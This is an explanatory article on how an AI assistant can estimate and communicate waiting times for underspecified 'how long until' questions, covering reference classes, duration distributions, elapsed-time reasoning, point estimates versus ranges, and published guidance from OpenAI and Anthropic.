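# How an AI assistant should answer "how long until" questions when it is unclear which past cases apply

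## What decides the answer to a "how long until" question

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude when a tax refund will arrive, how long a sprained ankle will hurt, or how much longer the bank will keep them on hold. Nobody can look up the answers, because these events haven't happened yet. An assistant can only estimate from how long similar cases took in the past.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. For the ankle, it might be all sprained ankles, sprains in people over sixty, or sprains that still hurt after two weeks. Durations differ within any such class, and the *distribution* is the record of how often each one occurs, such as how many sprains healed in a week, how many in two, and how many took months. A question is *underspecified* if it leaves out facts on which its answer depends, and "how long until" questions nearly always are.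 The person with the ankle seldom mentions whether it can bear weight. They often do mention the *elapsed time*, which is how long the process has already lasted when they ask, and this affects the answer a good deal.

A *point estimate* is a single duration given as the answer. The usual choice is the *median*, the duration that half the cases exceed. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that no other guess has a smaller average error when error is the number of days or minutes by which the guess misses. An *80% range* is meant to contain the true duration in 80 of 100 such answers, and is usually built by cutting off the shortest tenth and the longest tenth of the distribution. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right. A speaker whose 80% ranges contain the true duration only 50 times in 100 is poorly calibrated and overconfident.

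A well-calibrated answer is not necessarily useful. Ord considers a guesser who predicts that each person will live exactly as many more years as they have lived so far. If the guesser does this once in every year of every life, half the guesses are too low and half are too high. But the guesser also predicts that a ten-year-old will live ten more years and an eighty-year-old will live eighty more.

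Some events never happen. Suppose that of 1,000 parcels, 950 arrive in the first week, 40 arrive in the second, and 10 are lost. On the day of posting, the chance that a parcel will never arrive is 1%. After one week, 10 of the 50 outstanding parcels are lost, so the chance is 20%. After two weeks it is 100%. An 80% range given after one week has no upper end, because the slowest tenth of outcomes are all "never". Ord notes in a footnote that if a process has some chance of lasting forever, that chance grows as time passes. Any answer in days therefore assumes that the parcel will arrive, which becomes less likely as the days pass.

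### Which past cases count

Every case belongs to many classes, and the answer depends on which class is used. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Records of Englishmen, of fifty-year-olds and of people with tuberculosis are all relevant to Smith, but each leads to a different estimate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

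Looking for the class that fits the case best does not settle which class to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer who wants the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer requires everyone in the class to be identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. So the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to do that, each with its own death rate.

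Roth and Tolbert also take up an older puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people in the stands, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that Alfred sneaked in is 99% if one goes by the crowd, 10% if one goes by the scouts and 33% if one goes by the Canadians. (As it happens, the counts settle the matter. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, so at least one payer belongs to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Real records are seldom so obliging.)

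Tax refunds raise the same difficulty. In the 2026 American filing season, the IRS, the federal tax agency, sent over 80 percent of refunds through 20 March in less than 21 days, according to its release *Tax filing season progressing smoothly with timely refund processing* (2026). Yet the GAO (2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS took a month on average to process individual returns filed on paper, and that it had delayed millions of refunds because taxpayers had not supplied bank details. One person's refund can belong to all of these groups at once. The year also matters, because paper returns took about twice as long as they had the year before, so a prediction based on the previous year's records would have been about half the true figure.

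A narrower class fits the case at hand better but contains fewer past cases, which makes estimates less precise. Suppose 80% of the refunds in some class arrive within three weeks and someone estimates this share from a sample. The typical error is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 records and about 13 with 10. The philosopher Wallmann illustrates the resulting conflict with the question of whether Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man, smokes. We know that 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but only that the share among those aged 32 is between 20% and 50%. If both shares were exact, the one for 32-year-olds would be the better guide. Philosophers have proposed several rules for weighing fit against precision when the shares are not both exact, but they have not agreed on one.

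Using a machine-learning model does not solve the problem, because training one, on Roth and Tolbert's account, amounts to finding the groupings automatically. They are more hopeful about predictions made for large numbers of people. If two models make forecasts for many thousands of people and disagree about a good share of them, the people they disagree about form a reference class of their own, and the outcomes in that class will show that at least one of the models is wrong. An assistant that answers millions of refund questions is in this position, provided somebody records when the refunds arrive. A person asking about one refund today still faces Alfred's difficulty.

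### A wait that has lasted 20 minutes

Now let everyone agree on the class and leave only the distribution in doubt. A caller has been on hold for 20 minutes and asks how much longer it will take. The caller knows one thing about this particular wait, namely that it has not ended. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, spells out what follows from that. Waits shorter than 20 minutes drop out. The longer ones keep the relative odds they had before, and one scales them up until they again add to 100%. If S(t) is the share of waits that last longer than t, the chance that a wait which has reached t will go on for at least r more is

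S(t + r) / S(t)

and the median remaining time is the r at which this ratio equals one half.

If waits follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, about 84% of them last longer than 20 minutes. Half of that 84%, or 42% of all waits, last longer than 32 minutes, so at minute 20 the median remaining time is about 12 minutes. Only 16% of waits last longer than 40 minutes, and half of those end by minute 44, so at minute 40 the median remaining time is about 4 minutes. This is the familiar kind of waiting, in which the median remaining time falls as the wait goes on. An extreme case is a timer that always runs for exactly 30 minutes, which has exactly 10 minutes left after 20.

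An exponential distribution, by contrast, describes a process whose chance of ending in the next minute stays the same however long it has gone on. Caves uses the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. If the atom has already lasted 15 minutes, its expected remaining time is still 20 minutes. Similarly, if hold times are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, the median remaining time is about 7 minutes when the call begins, and it is the same at minute 20 and minute 40.

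In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, a few cases last many times longer than the typical one. If the tail follows a power law with index 1, the share of waits longer than t is proportional to 1/t. Of the waits that reach 20 minutes, half reach 40, a third reach 60 and a tenth reach 200. The median remaining time equals the time already spent on hold, rising from 20 minutes at minute 20 to 40 minutes at minute 40.

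| Distribution of hold times | Median left at 20 min | 80% range at 20 min | Median left at 40 min | 80% range at 40 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, mean 30, standard deviation 10 | 12 | 3 to 24 | 4 | 1 to 11 |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 7 | 1 to 23 | 7 | 1 to 23 |
| Power law, tail index 1 | 20 | 2 to 180 | 40 | 4 to 360 |

At minute 20 the lower ends of the ranges are nearly the same, because the caller might get through in the next few minutes under any of the three distributions. The ranges differ mainly at the upper end, which is three hours for the power law and less than half an hour for the other two. The normal and exponential ranges are so similar at minute 20 that a caller who heard only the range could not tell which distribution the assistant had used, but 20 minutes later the two ranges no longer look alike.

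The difference comes from the *hazard rate*, the chance that a process which is still running will end in the next moment. Between minute 20 and minute 40, the chance of getting through within the next minute rises from 3% to about 14% for the normal distribution, stays just under 10% for the exponential, and falls from about 5% to a little over 2% for the power law. The expected remaining time grows with elapsed time when the hazard rate falls and shrinks when it rises. Ord treats the exponential as the border between these two cases.

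*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) reports that researchers disagreed about which of these describes a real telephone queue. Traditional queue models imply exponential tails, while several analyses that were new at the time pointed to power laws. So an assistant could get all the arithmetic right and still be unable to tell the caller whether the 20 minutes already spent waiting should encourage them.

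The time already spent waiting is weak evidence compared with most of what the caller might find out. Caves (2008) remarks in *Predicting future duration from present age* that observing a process as it unfolds is usually worth more than carefully stating what one believed beforehand. A recorded message that two callers are ahead in the queue would improve the prediction more than any choice among the three distributions.

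### Prediction rules, and when the observer arrived

Griffiths and Tenenbaum wanted a standard for judging people's everyday guesses, so they worked out what an ideal guesser would predict from the elapsed time, t, alone. The guesser starts with a *prior*, the distribution one assumes for the total duration, T, before considering the details of the case. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each T given t is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of observing t if that T is the true one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that the observer encounters the process at a random moment between its start and end, so every t between 0 and T is equally likely, with density 1/T.

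With a power-law prior, in which the density of T is proportional to T^(−γ), the extra factor gives T^(−(γ+1)) for every T of at least t. The chance that the total exceeds some value x is then (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the prediction:

predicted total = 2^(1/γ) × t

The prediction is a fixed multiple of the amount seen so far. The rule works for any quantity that accumulates. Griffiths and Tenenbaum illustrate it with films' box-office takings, for which the multiple is about 1.5. A film that has taken $40 million should end near $60 million, and one that has taken $6 million should end near $9 million.

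The Erlang prior has a density proportional to T × e^(−T/β). It rises to a hump and then falls away exponentially, and it roughly fits the number of years that members of the US House of Representatives serve. Multiplying by 1/T cancels the T in front. What remains is a plain exponential, the chance that the total exceeds x is e^(−(x−t)/β), and the point at which this equals one half is

predicted total = t + β ln 2

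where ln 2 is about 0.69. The guesser always adds the same amount. A normal prior yields no formula as simple as these. Its prediction stays close to the mean while t is small, and once t has passed the mean it creeps along just above t. The rules do not transfer from one kind of process to another: as Griffiths and Tenenbaum observe, the multiple that suits films would have a ten-year-old girl die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 live to 112.

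The factor 1/T is the weakest part of the rule when the person asking has watched the process from the start. It shortens every prediction, especially when the distribution has a heavy tail. If the tail has index 1, the density falls as 1/T², so γ is 2. For the caller at minute 20, the rule then predicts a total of 1.41 × 20, or 28 minutes, which leaves 8 more minutes of waiting. Conditioning only on the wait not having ended gave 20 more minutes.

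An example in the textbook *Think Bayes, Second Edition* helps to locate the error. Gaps between trains last 5 minutes or 10 minutes, equally often. A passenger who arrives at a random time has a 2/3 chance of arriving in a 10-minute gap, because the long gaps take up twice as much of the day. Suppose the passenger then learns that the last train left 3 minutes ago. The probability density of arriving at that point is 1/T in a gap of T minutes, so it is 1/5 in a short gap and 1/10 in a long one. This favours the short gap two to one, which brings the odds back to even. One could also get even odds by starting from the equal number of short and long gaps and noting that both kinds last longer than 3 minutes. Somebody who used the 1/T density but forgot that passengers are more likely to arrive in long gaps would put the probability of a short gap at 2/3.

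Caves proves the general version while criticizing a rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that predicts remaining time from elapsed time alone. The chance of meeting a process in progress is proportional to its total length T, and this cancels the factor 1/T. The rules of Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore hold as stated only if the prior already describes processes met in progress. A survey of everyone on hold at noon that recorded how long each call eventually lasted would supply such a prior. A company's log of finished calls counts each wait once, so the factor 1/T doesn't belong with a prior based on that log, even for an observer who arrived at random.

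The calculation is even simpler when the user knows when the process began, as with someone who filed a tax return 21 days ago or has been on hold since two o'clock. The assistant only has to rule out total durations shorter than the time already elapsed and rescale the probabilities of the rest. For a power-law prior, the multiple becomes 2^(1/(γ−1)), which requires γ above 1 and gives the doubling from 20 minutes to 40 when γ is 2. The Erlang rule becomes less simple because the median remaining time now changes as the user waits. With β at 10 minutes, it starts near 17 minutes, is a little under 10 at minute 20, and slowly approaches 7.

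### A refund on day 21

The answer to a single question can depend on both the choice of class and the shape of the distribution. A user writes that they filed their tax return 21 days ago and asks how long until the refund comes. Suppose that 90% of refunds are routine and the other 10% go to review, with exponentially distributed waits that average 10 days and 90 days respectively. These figures are invented, but the split has a real counterpart. IBTimes UK's *Where's My Refund* (2026) relays a warning that refunds can take longer when they need additional review or verification. Under the invented figures, 81% of refunds arrive within 21 days, which is close to the IRS's own number, but one matching point is little evidence about the rest of the distribution.

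Suppose that of 1,000 refunds, 900 are routine and 100 will go to review. By day 21, about 12% of the routine refunds (110) and 79% of those under review (79) are still outstanding. The user's refund is one of these 189, so the chance that it is under review is 79 out of 189, or 42%. That chance was 10% on the day of filing, and it has more than quadrupled even though the user has heard nothing.

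| What one knows on day 21 | Median remaining | Mean remaining | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine (58% likely) | 7 days | 10 days | 1 to 23 days |
| Under review (42% likely) | 62 days | 90 days | 9 to 207 days |
| Only that it has not come | 14 days | 43 days | 2 to 129 days |

The median time left for either kind of refund doesn't depend on how long the user has already waited. It is always 7 days for a routine refund and 62 for one under review. If the user doesn't know which kind they have, the median rises as they wait, from 8 days at filing to 14 on day 21 and about 45 on day 42, when the chance of review has reached 82%. The refund hasn't slowed down, but the wait has made it more likely to be under review. Ord describes this mechanism in general terms. When a population mixes cases with different constant hazard rates, the fast cases leave early, so survival is evidence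 that a case is slow. Ord gives the example of radioactive isotopes, which show the effect when mixed but not individually.

The blended figures are odd answers to give anyone. The median is 14 days, but only about one such refund in six will arrive between 10 and 20 days from now, because most routine refunds will come sooner and most reviewed ones much later. The mean of 43 days is even less typical, because the slow cases raise it, and nearly three refunds in four will arrive before it. Learning which kind of refund it is would change the answer a great deal but would not always make it more precise. If the refund turns out to be under review, the 80% range widens from 127 days to nearly 200.

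The figures also depend on the 10% share of refunds that go to review, which varies with the reference class. On day 21, the median remaining time is 10 days if 5% of refunds in the right class for this user go to review, and 25 days if 20% do. The user has given no information that would show which class applies.

The assistant could give one figure, most naturally the 14 days. It could give a range and state the assumption behind it, for instance that the user's refund is like refunds in general. It could ask whether the tax office has sent a notice of review, or save the user a turn by answering for both cases, saying the refund should take about a week if it is routine and about two months if it is under review. Or it could give no figure, on the grounds that any number would be *false precision*, which implies that the speaker knows a duration more exactly than they do, and send the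 user to the tax office's tracking page.

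## The case for giving one figure

People who ask when a refund will come are usually deciding something, such as whether they need to borrow to pay next month's rent. They can do much more with "about two weeks" than with "2 to 129 days", the 80% range for the refund on day 21, because that range rules out hardly anything they had thought possible.

Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts ought to be probability distributions, but accepts that many practical situations require a single value, whether for making decisions, for communicating or out of tradition. In 2018, the US immigration agency, USCIS, began posting two processing times for certain forms, showing how long it took to complete 50% and 93% of cases (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *USCIS redesigns processing times webpage*). LexisNexis (2022) reports that the agency later replaced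 the two times with one, the time within which 80% of cases finish. The agency wanted to simplify the page and help applicants estimate their own wait.

### Why people prefer narrow answers

The main experimental support comes from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), in which participants in three studies ranked estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the comparisons. Participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the true number was 159. Although only the wide estimate contains that number, 90% preferred the narrow one.

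*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes a task in which people imagined being a senator who had asked two aides how much the federal government spent on education. One aide answered $20 billion to $40 billion, and the other answered $18 billion to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) reports that 80% of participants preferred the narrower estimate, which did not include the true figure.

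Yaniv and Foster explain these choices by a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but is less informative. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the truth to the middle of the range, divided by the range's width. By this measure "120 to 140" UN members is off by about 1.5 widths and "130 to 132" by 14, although their midpoints are almost equally wrong. A second term increases with width, and the listener prefers the estimate with the lower total.

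In both examples, the narrow range also had the midpoint closer to the truth (145 against 175 for the UN, $19 billion against $30 billion for education), so some participants may have preferred it because it was the better guess. That would support giving a single figure just as well. A more serious limitation is that the participants already knew the right answers and weren't using the estimates to plan anything.

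People who give estimates also seem to dislike wide ranges. In the 1997 experiments, three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose how precise to be, as if a friend had asked. The second gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The instructions hardly affected the width of the ranges, which contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the typical person in the second group would have needed ranges 17 times wider. Someone who would put the US population at 200 to 260 million would have needed a range a billion wide. Yaniv and Foster report that students who hear about such corrections call the resulting estimates worthless.

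They also point out that a speaker gets credit for being informative immediately, but for being accurate only later, when the truth comes out. For example, a user waiting for a refund judges the assistant's answer weeks before the money arrives. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people like to hear than of what helps them. People can also be most tempted to be precise when precision does the most harm. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave more precise answers than their own confidence supported, particularly when they knew little.

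### Which figure to quote

The refund on day 21 has at least three candidate figures: the median of 14 days, the mean of 43 days, and the 90th percentile of 129 days. Gneiting argues that nobody can call one of them best without first specifying either the penalty for a miss or the point of the distribution they want.

If the penalty is the number of days the figure is off by, the best figure is the median, as Ord pointed out. Each one-day increase in the figure reduces the error by a day for every refund that arrives later and adds a day for every refund that arrives earlier, so raising the figure reduces the total error until half the refunds arrive earlier.

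If the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty equals the variance of the durations plus (figure − mean)². The figure affects only the second term, which is zero when the figure equals the mean. Squaring makes an error of 100 days count a hundred times as much as an error of 10, so the best figure rises from 14 days to 43.

Often a late refund hurts more than an early one. Let each day of lateness cost L and each day of earliness cost E, and let F be the share of refunds that arrive by the quoted day. One more day on the figure saves L for the share 1 − F and costs E for the share F. The two balance when L × (1 − F) = E × F, which gives

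F = L / (L + E)

If a day late is as bad as a day early, F is one half and the best figure is again the median. For someone whose rent cheque will bounce if the money is late, a day late might be nine times as bad as a day early, so F is 9/10 and the best figure is 129 days. If it is three times as bad, the best figure is 48 days. A customer who has to be at home when the repair van comes loses more if it arrives early, and should get a figure below the median.

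The table applies each penalty to the three candidates, using the invented refund figures. The third column gives the square root of the average squared miss, and the last column weights each early day by 1 and each late day by 9.

| Figure quoted | Average miss (days) | Root-mean-square miss (days) | Average cost, late days counted ninefold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (median) | 38 | 77 | 307 |
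| 43 days (mean) | 46 | 71 | 234 |
| 129 days (90th percentile) | 104 | 111 | 175 |

Each candidate figure scores best under the penalty that suits it, so judging it by a different penalty can make a good forecaster look bad. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a statistician, who knew the process and always forecast the true mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

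An assistant seldom knows how much a delay would harm the user, so the median is a reasonable default. It is also easier to check than the mean. If somebody checks the records after 60 days, some refunds will still be outstanding. The median is known if half have arrived, but the mean depends on how long the slowest take, and is infinite if some never arrive. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) proves that one can still score forecasts of the median and other percentiles soundly when the record shows only that some events came after a fixed cut-off. Forecasts of the mean cannot be scored this way.

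If the user does mention the rent, the assistant should quote a higher percentile. USCIS publishes the 80th percentile, which suits applicants for whom each day past the quoted time is four times as bad as each day before it. The American Immigration Lawyers Association would replace that figure with the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, because these also show how much processing times vary.

### Quoting a cautious wait

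*Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with patients at a Chicago hospital. The researchers built a program to predict each patient's wait, and staff announced the median, the 70th percentile or the 90th percentile of the prediction. The experiment lasted four weeks, with one policy per week and no announcement in the first, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022). That article describes the two higher figures as the program's estimate plus 20% and plus 40%, so it is unclear how much was added to the estimates patients heard.

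Patients who were told a wait time gave satisfaction scores 21% higher on average, according to the Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*. An earlier account, DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients' Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times* (2021), gives the increase as 18%. Telling patients the median wait had no effect, however. The 70th percentile raised scores most, followed by the 90th.

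Ansari and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion. Patients compare their wait with the announced one, and an extra half hour annoys them more than a saved half hour pleases them. But a very long estimate disappoints them from the start. In the formula above, the 70th percentile is the best figure if running a minute over the estimate is a little over twice as bad as finishing a minute under it. For the refund, that figure would be 35 days.

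*Improving outpatient satisfaction by extending expected waiting time* offers some support from imagined waits. People who expected to wait 2.5 hours rated a two-hour wait at 66.7, while people who expected 1.5 hours rated it at 50.1. The expectation made little difference to ratings of one-hour and three-hour waits. Loss aversion predicts this pattern, because only the two-hour wait was early for one group and late for the other.

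The Chicago result is weak evidence for padding. The study tested each policy for one week at one hospital, so an unusually busy week could be mistaken for the effect of an announcement. It also measured satisfaction among patients already in the waiting room, who have little left to plan. *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, which covers 1.3 million visits to 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong, concludes that announcing the median wait instead of the higher 95th percentile would improve the system.

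Some padding may only make up for poor forecasts. Hospitals have commonly posted a rolling average of recent waits, which falls behind when the waiting room fills up because it covers only patients whom staff have already seen. *Accurate Emergency Department Wait Time Prediction* tests an alternative called Q-Lasso, which combines statistical learning with a simplified model of patient flow. On past records of less urgent patients at four very different hospitals, Q-Lasso beat the rolling averages, largely by correcting predictions that were too short. Such errors can be very large, since a 40-minute estimate can be hours too short but no more than 40 minutes too long. At the San Mateo Medical Center, which adopted the method, the mean squared error was over 30% lower than the best rolling average would have produced. That makes the root-mean-square error at least 16% smaller, which is useful,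 but most of the error remains and the live result comes from a single hospital.

Deliberately padding an estimate may be dishonest. Shepperd, Sweeny and Cherry, in *Influencing audience satisfaction by manipulating expectations*, found that restaurant staff knowingly overstate waits to influence how customers feel. An assistant that quoted 35 days as if it were the middle of the distribution would be doing the same thing. Padding may also stop working. The Tuck School of Business reports that Debo expects patients to notice it eventually and subtract it. The assistant can avoid both problems by saying what the figure means, for instance that seven in ten refunds like this one arrive within five weeks.

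### "17 days" and "about two weeks"

The main objection to a single figure is false precision. An assistant that says "17 days" sounds as if it can predict the wait to the day, and listeners do take exact wording as a sign of precision. Zhang and Schwarz told 267 people that a car repair would take "30 days", "31 days" or "1 month", then asked for the shortest and longest wait they might face. People told "30 days" or "31 days" gave estimates about 20 days apart on average, compared with 25 for those told "1 month". In a second study, 90 students marked the earliest and latest likely completion dates of a construction project on a calendar. The dates were 140 days apart when the announcement said "1 year" and 84 days apart when it said "52 weeks".

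People took "104 weeks" as more exact than "2 years" when the estimate came from a carmaker's chief research officer, but not when it was a rumour on a fan website. The effect disappeared when the speaker seemed ignorant or untrustworthy, so exact wording misleads the users who trust the assistant most.

Defenders of the single figure can reply that this argument counts against "17 days" but not "about two weeks". For the refund on day 21, rounding 17 days to 14 changes the average miss of 38 days by only about three and a half hours. People also understand round figures as approximate. According to Sassoon and Zevakhina, in *Granularity Shifting*, people tend to read short numerals such as "ten" more loosely than long ones such as "nine point three". In Yaniv and Foster's example, two people both arrive at 5:15, and the one who promised "5:00 pm" seems really late, while the one who promised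 "fivish" doesn't.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, sees a weakness in this reply. Language has few ways to mark degrees of uncertainty, and speakers do not always mean round numbers as approximations. For example, an employee who gives two weeks' notice means fourteen days. Adding "about" shows that a figure is approximate, but not how approximate. Someone who hears "about two weeks" may reasonably picture one to three weeks. But only 27% of the refunds still outstanding on day 21 will arrive in that window, and more than a fifth will take over two months.

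## The case for giving a range and its assumption

An assistant can show how approximate "about two weeks" is by adding a range. On this view, it should answer at once with a typical figure, a range, and the assumption that would change the answer most if false. For the refund on day 21, it might reply, "Probably about a week, though it could be anything from a day to a bit over three weeks, provided the tax office hasn't pulled your return for review." The user can then plan around a week, see how late the money might be, and know to check whether the return is under review.

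*Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) similarly argues that telling a cancer patient "6 months" implies more precision than doctors have. Patients also often take the figure as a limit, so someone still alive a year later concludes that the doctor was wrong, even though half of patients outlive a correct median.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

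OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives much the same advice on assumptions. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous, the assistant should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and say what further information would help. For example, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester, and it violates the spec if it only asks which one they mean.

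For uncertain quantities, OpenAI recommends round numbers and words like "about", and allows ranges where appropriate. For example, it accepts "100-150 species" but not "127 species" as an estimate of how many large animal species died out in the last ice age. But it also says that by default the assistant should "avoid quantifying its uncertainty (e.g., using percentages or confidence intervals)". That permits "one to three weeks" but discourages calling it an 80% range. Without such a label, the user can't tell whether the range covers half of all refunds or nearly all of them. The assistant could perhaps work around the rule by describing past cases, as in "eight in ten refunds like yours take between one day and three weeks". Because the rule is a default, the assistant can also give the odds to a user who asks for them.

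OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An 80% range is right four times in five, so under this ranking, giving one is better than not answering only if a wrong range does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. The ranking doesn't quantify the harm or the good, which depend on the user's plans.

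These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update revised the advice on false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but neither entry mentions a change to the advice on assumptions or ranges. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document is partly a target, which the company's models do not yet fully meet. In its introduction to the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to meet "high standards of honesty". A falsely exact date would not meet those standards, and arguably a range too wide to ever be wrong would not either.

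### Building the range

To build an 80% range, the assistant chooses a reference class, finds the durations that exclude the fastest 10% and slowest 10% of cases in it, adjusts for the time already elapsed, and rounds.

The correction for elapsed time matters most when the user has already waited a long time. If a share F of the class has finished by now, the range for the cases still outstanding runs between these two percentiles of the original class:

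lower end: F + 0.1 × (1 − F)

upper end: F + 0.9 × (1 − F)

In the invented refund figures, 81% of refunds have arrived by day 21, so only the slowest 19% are relevant to a user who is still waiting. The range for those refunds runs from the 83rd to the 98th percentile of all refunds, with a median near the 91st.

Official processing times usually don't cover what to expect once they have passed. The time in which the immigration agency finishes 80% of cases and the IRS's 21 days are each in effect the upper end of a range, and a good guide for someone who has just filed. Someone still waiting after the immigration agency's 80% mark learns only that their case is among the slowest fifth.

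An assistant might try to fill the gap by assuming an exponential distribution in which 80% of refunds arrive within 21 days. On day 21, it would then tell the user to expect about 9 more days, with a range of 1 to 30. But under the invented figures, a third of the refunds still outstanding take more than 30 more days.

A second published percentile would reveal the mistake. The immigration agency, for example, used to post times for both 50% and 93% of cases. In an exponential distribution, the 93% time is 3.8 times the 50% time. For the invented refunds, it is 5.7 times the 50% time, so the slow cases are much slower than they would be in an exponential distribution.

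Rounding a range can also exclude cases it should cover. "2 to 129 days" is far too exact, but "3 to 120 days" covers only 73% of the outstanding refunds because it trims both ends. Rounding outwards is safer, for example to "anything from a day or two to four and a half months".

### Multiples of the median

Often the assistant has a fair idea of how long the typical case takes and knows little else. If the durations are exponential, the median is enough to produce the whole range. The share of cases that last longer than t is 2^(−t/m), where m is the median, because half the remaining cases end in each period of length m. Setting this share equal to 1 − p and solving for t gives the duration within which a share p of cases finish:

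t = m × log₂(1 / (1 − p))

If waits are exponential, the middle half of cases last between about 0.4 and 2 times the median. One in ten is shorter than 0.15 times the median, and one in ten is longer than 3.3 times. The time already spent waiting doesn't affect how long an exponential wait has left, so the same multiples apply to the remaining time at any point. For example, a routine refund with a median of 7 days to go has an 80% range of 1 to 23 days.

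Stockler and colleagues proposed a rounded version for doctors: half to double the median for the middle half of patients, a sixth of the median for the worst case, and three to four times the median for the best. They compared it with the survival of 102 people with incurable cancer at a hospital in Sydney. For each patient, an oncologist had estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The median estimates were right on average, since half the patients outlived them, but only 29% of these estimates came within a third of actual survival.

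The ranges did much better. About 61% of patients lived between half and double the estimated median, 4% lived no more than a sixth of it, and 6% lived at least three to four times as long. A range set by simple multiples of the median, from a sixth to three or four times, contained about 90% of the survival times, while the range between the oncologists' own worst-case and best-case estimates contained 73%. Both figures probably overstate the forecasts' accuracy. Sixteen patients were still alive at the last count and could still outlive the upper limits, and the oncologists had recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably the more predictable ones.

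Later work turned the rule into a web tool. *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the tool with 33 oncologists and 222 patients. The oncologist enters the median survival of similar patients, and the tool multiplies it by 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 3. If the median is 12 months, the worst case is less than 3 months, the most likely case is 6 to 24 months, and the best case is 3 years or more. Of the patients, 7% died within the worst-case period, 51% lived for a time in the most likely range, and 13% reached the best case. In total, 80% lived for a time between the worst-case and best-case limits, which is the share an 80% range should contain. Where a study has published a survival curve, *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* proposes reading the scenarios from its percentiles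 instead of using the multiples.

Of the patients who answered the question, 91% found the three scenarios helpful, although 41% also found them upsetting. More valued hearing the best case (92%) or the worst case (81%) than the median (78%). However, all of them had wanted numbers, and the trial had no comparison group that received a single figure. The best direct comparison is an earlier survey, cited by Nahm and colleagues, that asked 505 people with experience of cancer to consider an imaginary patient. In that survey, 88% chose three scenarios and 5% chose a single median.

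The multiples depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. The table compares several distributions from the earlier examples and shows every figure as a multiple of the median time remaining.

| What is being predicted | One in ten is shorter than | Middle half | One in ten is longer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any exponential wait | 0.15 | 0.4 to 2 | 3.3 |
| Survival, by the rule that Nahm and colleagues tested | 0.25 | 0.5 to 2 | 3 |
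| Normal hold time, when the call begins | 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Power-law hold time, at minute 20 or 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 3 | 9 |
| Refund of unknown kind, on day 21 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 3.4 | 9 |

Each kind of refund follows an exponential distribution, but the mixture has almost the same multiples as the power law. Applying the exponential rule to the mixture's median of 14 days gives a range of 2 to 46 days, but about a quarter of these refunds take longer than 46 days. Stockler and colleagues had expected a similar problem with their own patients, who had many different cancers, and called the exponential curve's good fit "fortuitous". The rule is safest when all the cases are of one kind, and an assistant often can't tell whether they are when a question is underspecified.

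### Ranges in an emergency department

Hospitals can work out a range from their own records. *A Patient-Centered Information System (myED) for Emergency Care Journeys* (Westphal, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that shows emergency patients how long they will wait for each test or consultation. A patient might read that a CT scan is 10 to 30 minutes away. The range runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile of a forecast based on factors such as the time of day, the urgency of the case, the length of the queue and how long the last patient waited. The site updates it every five minutes.

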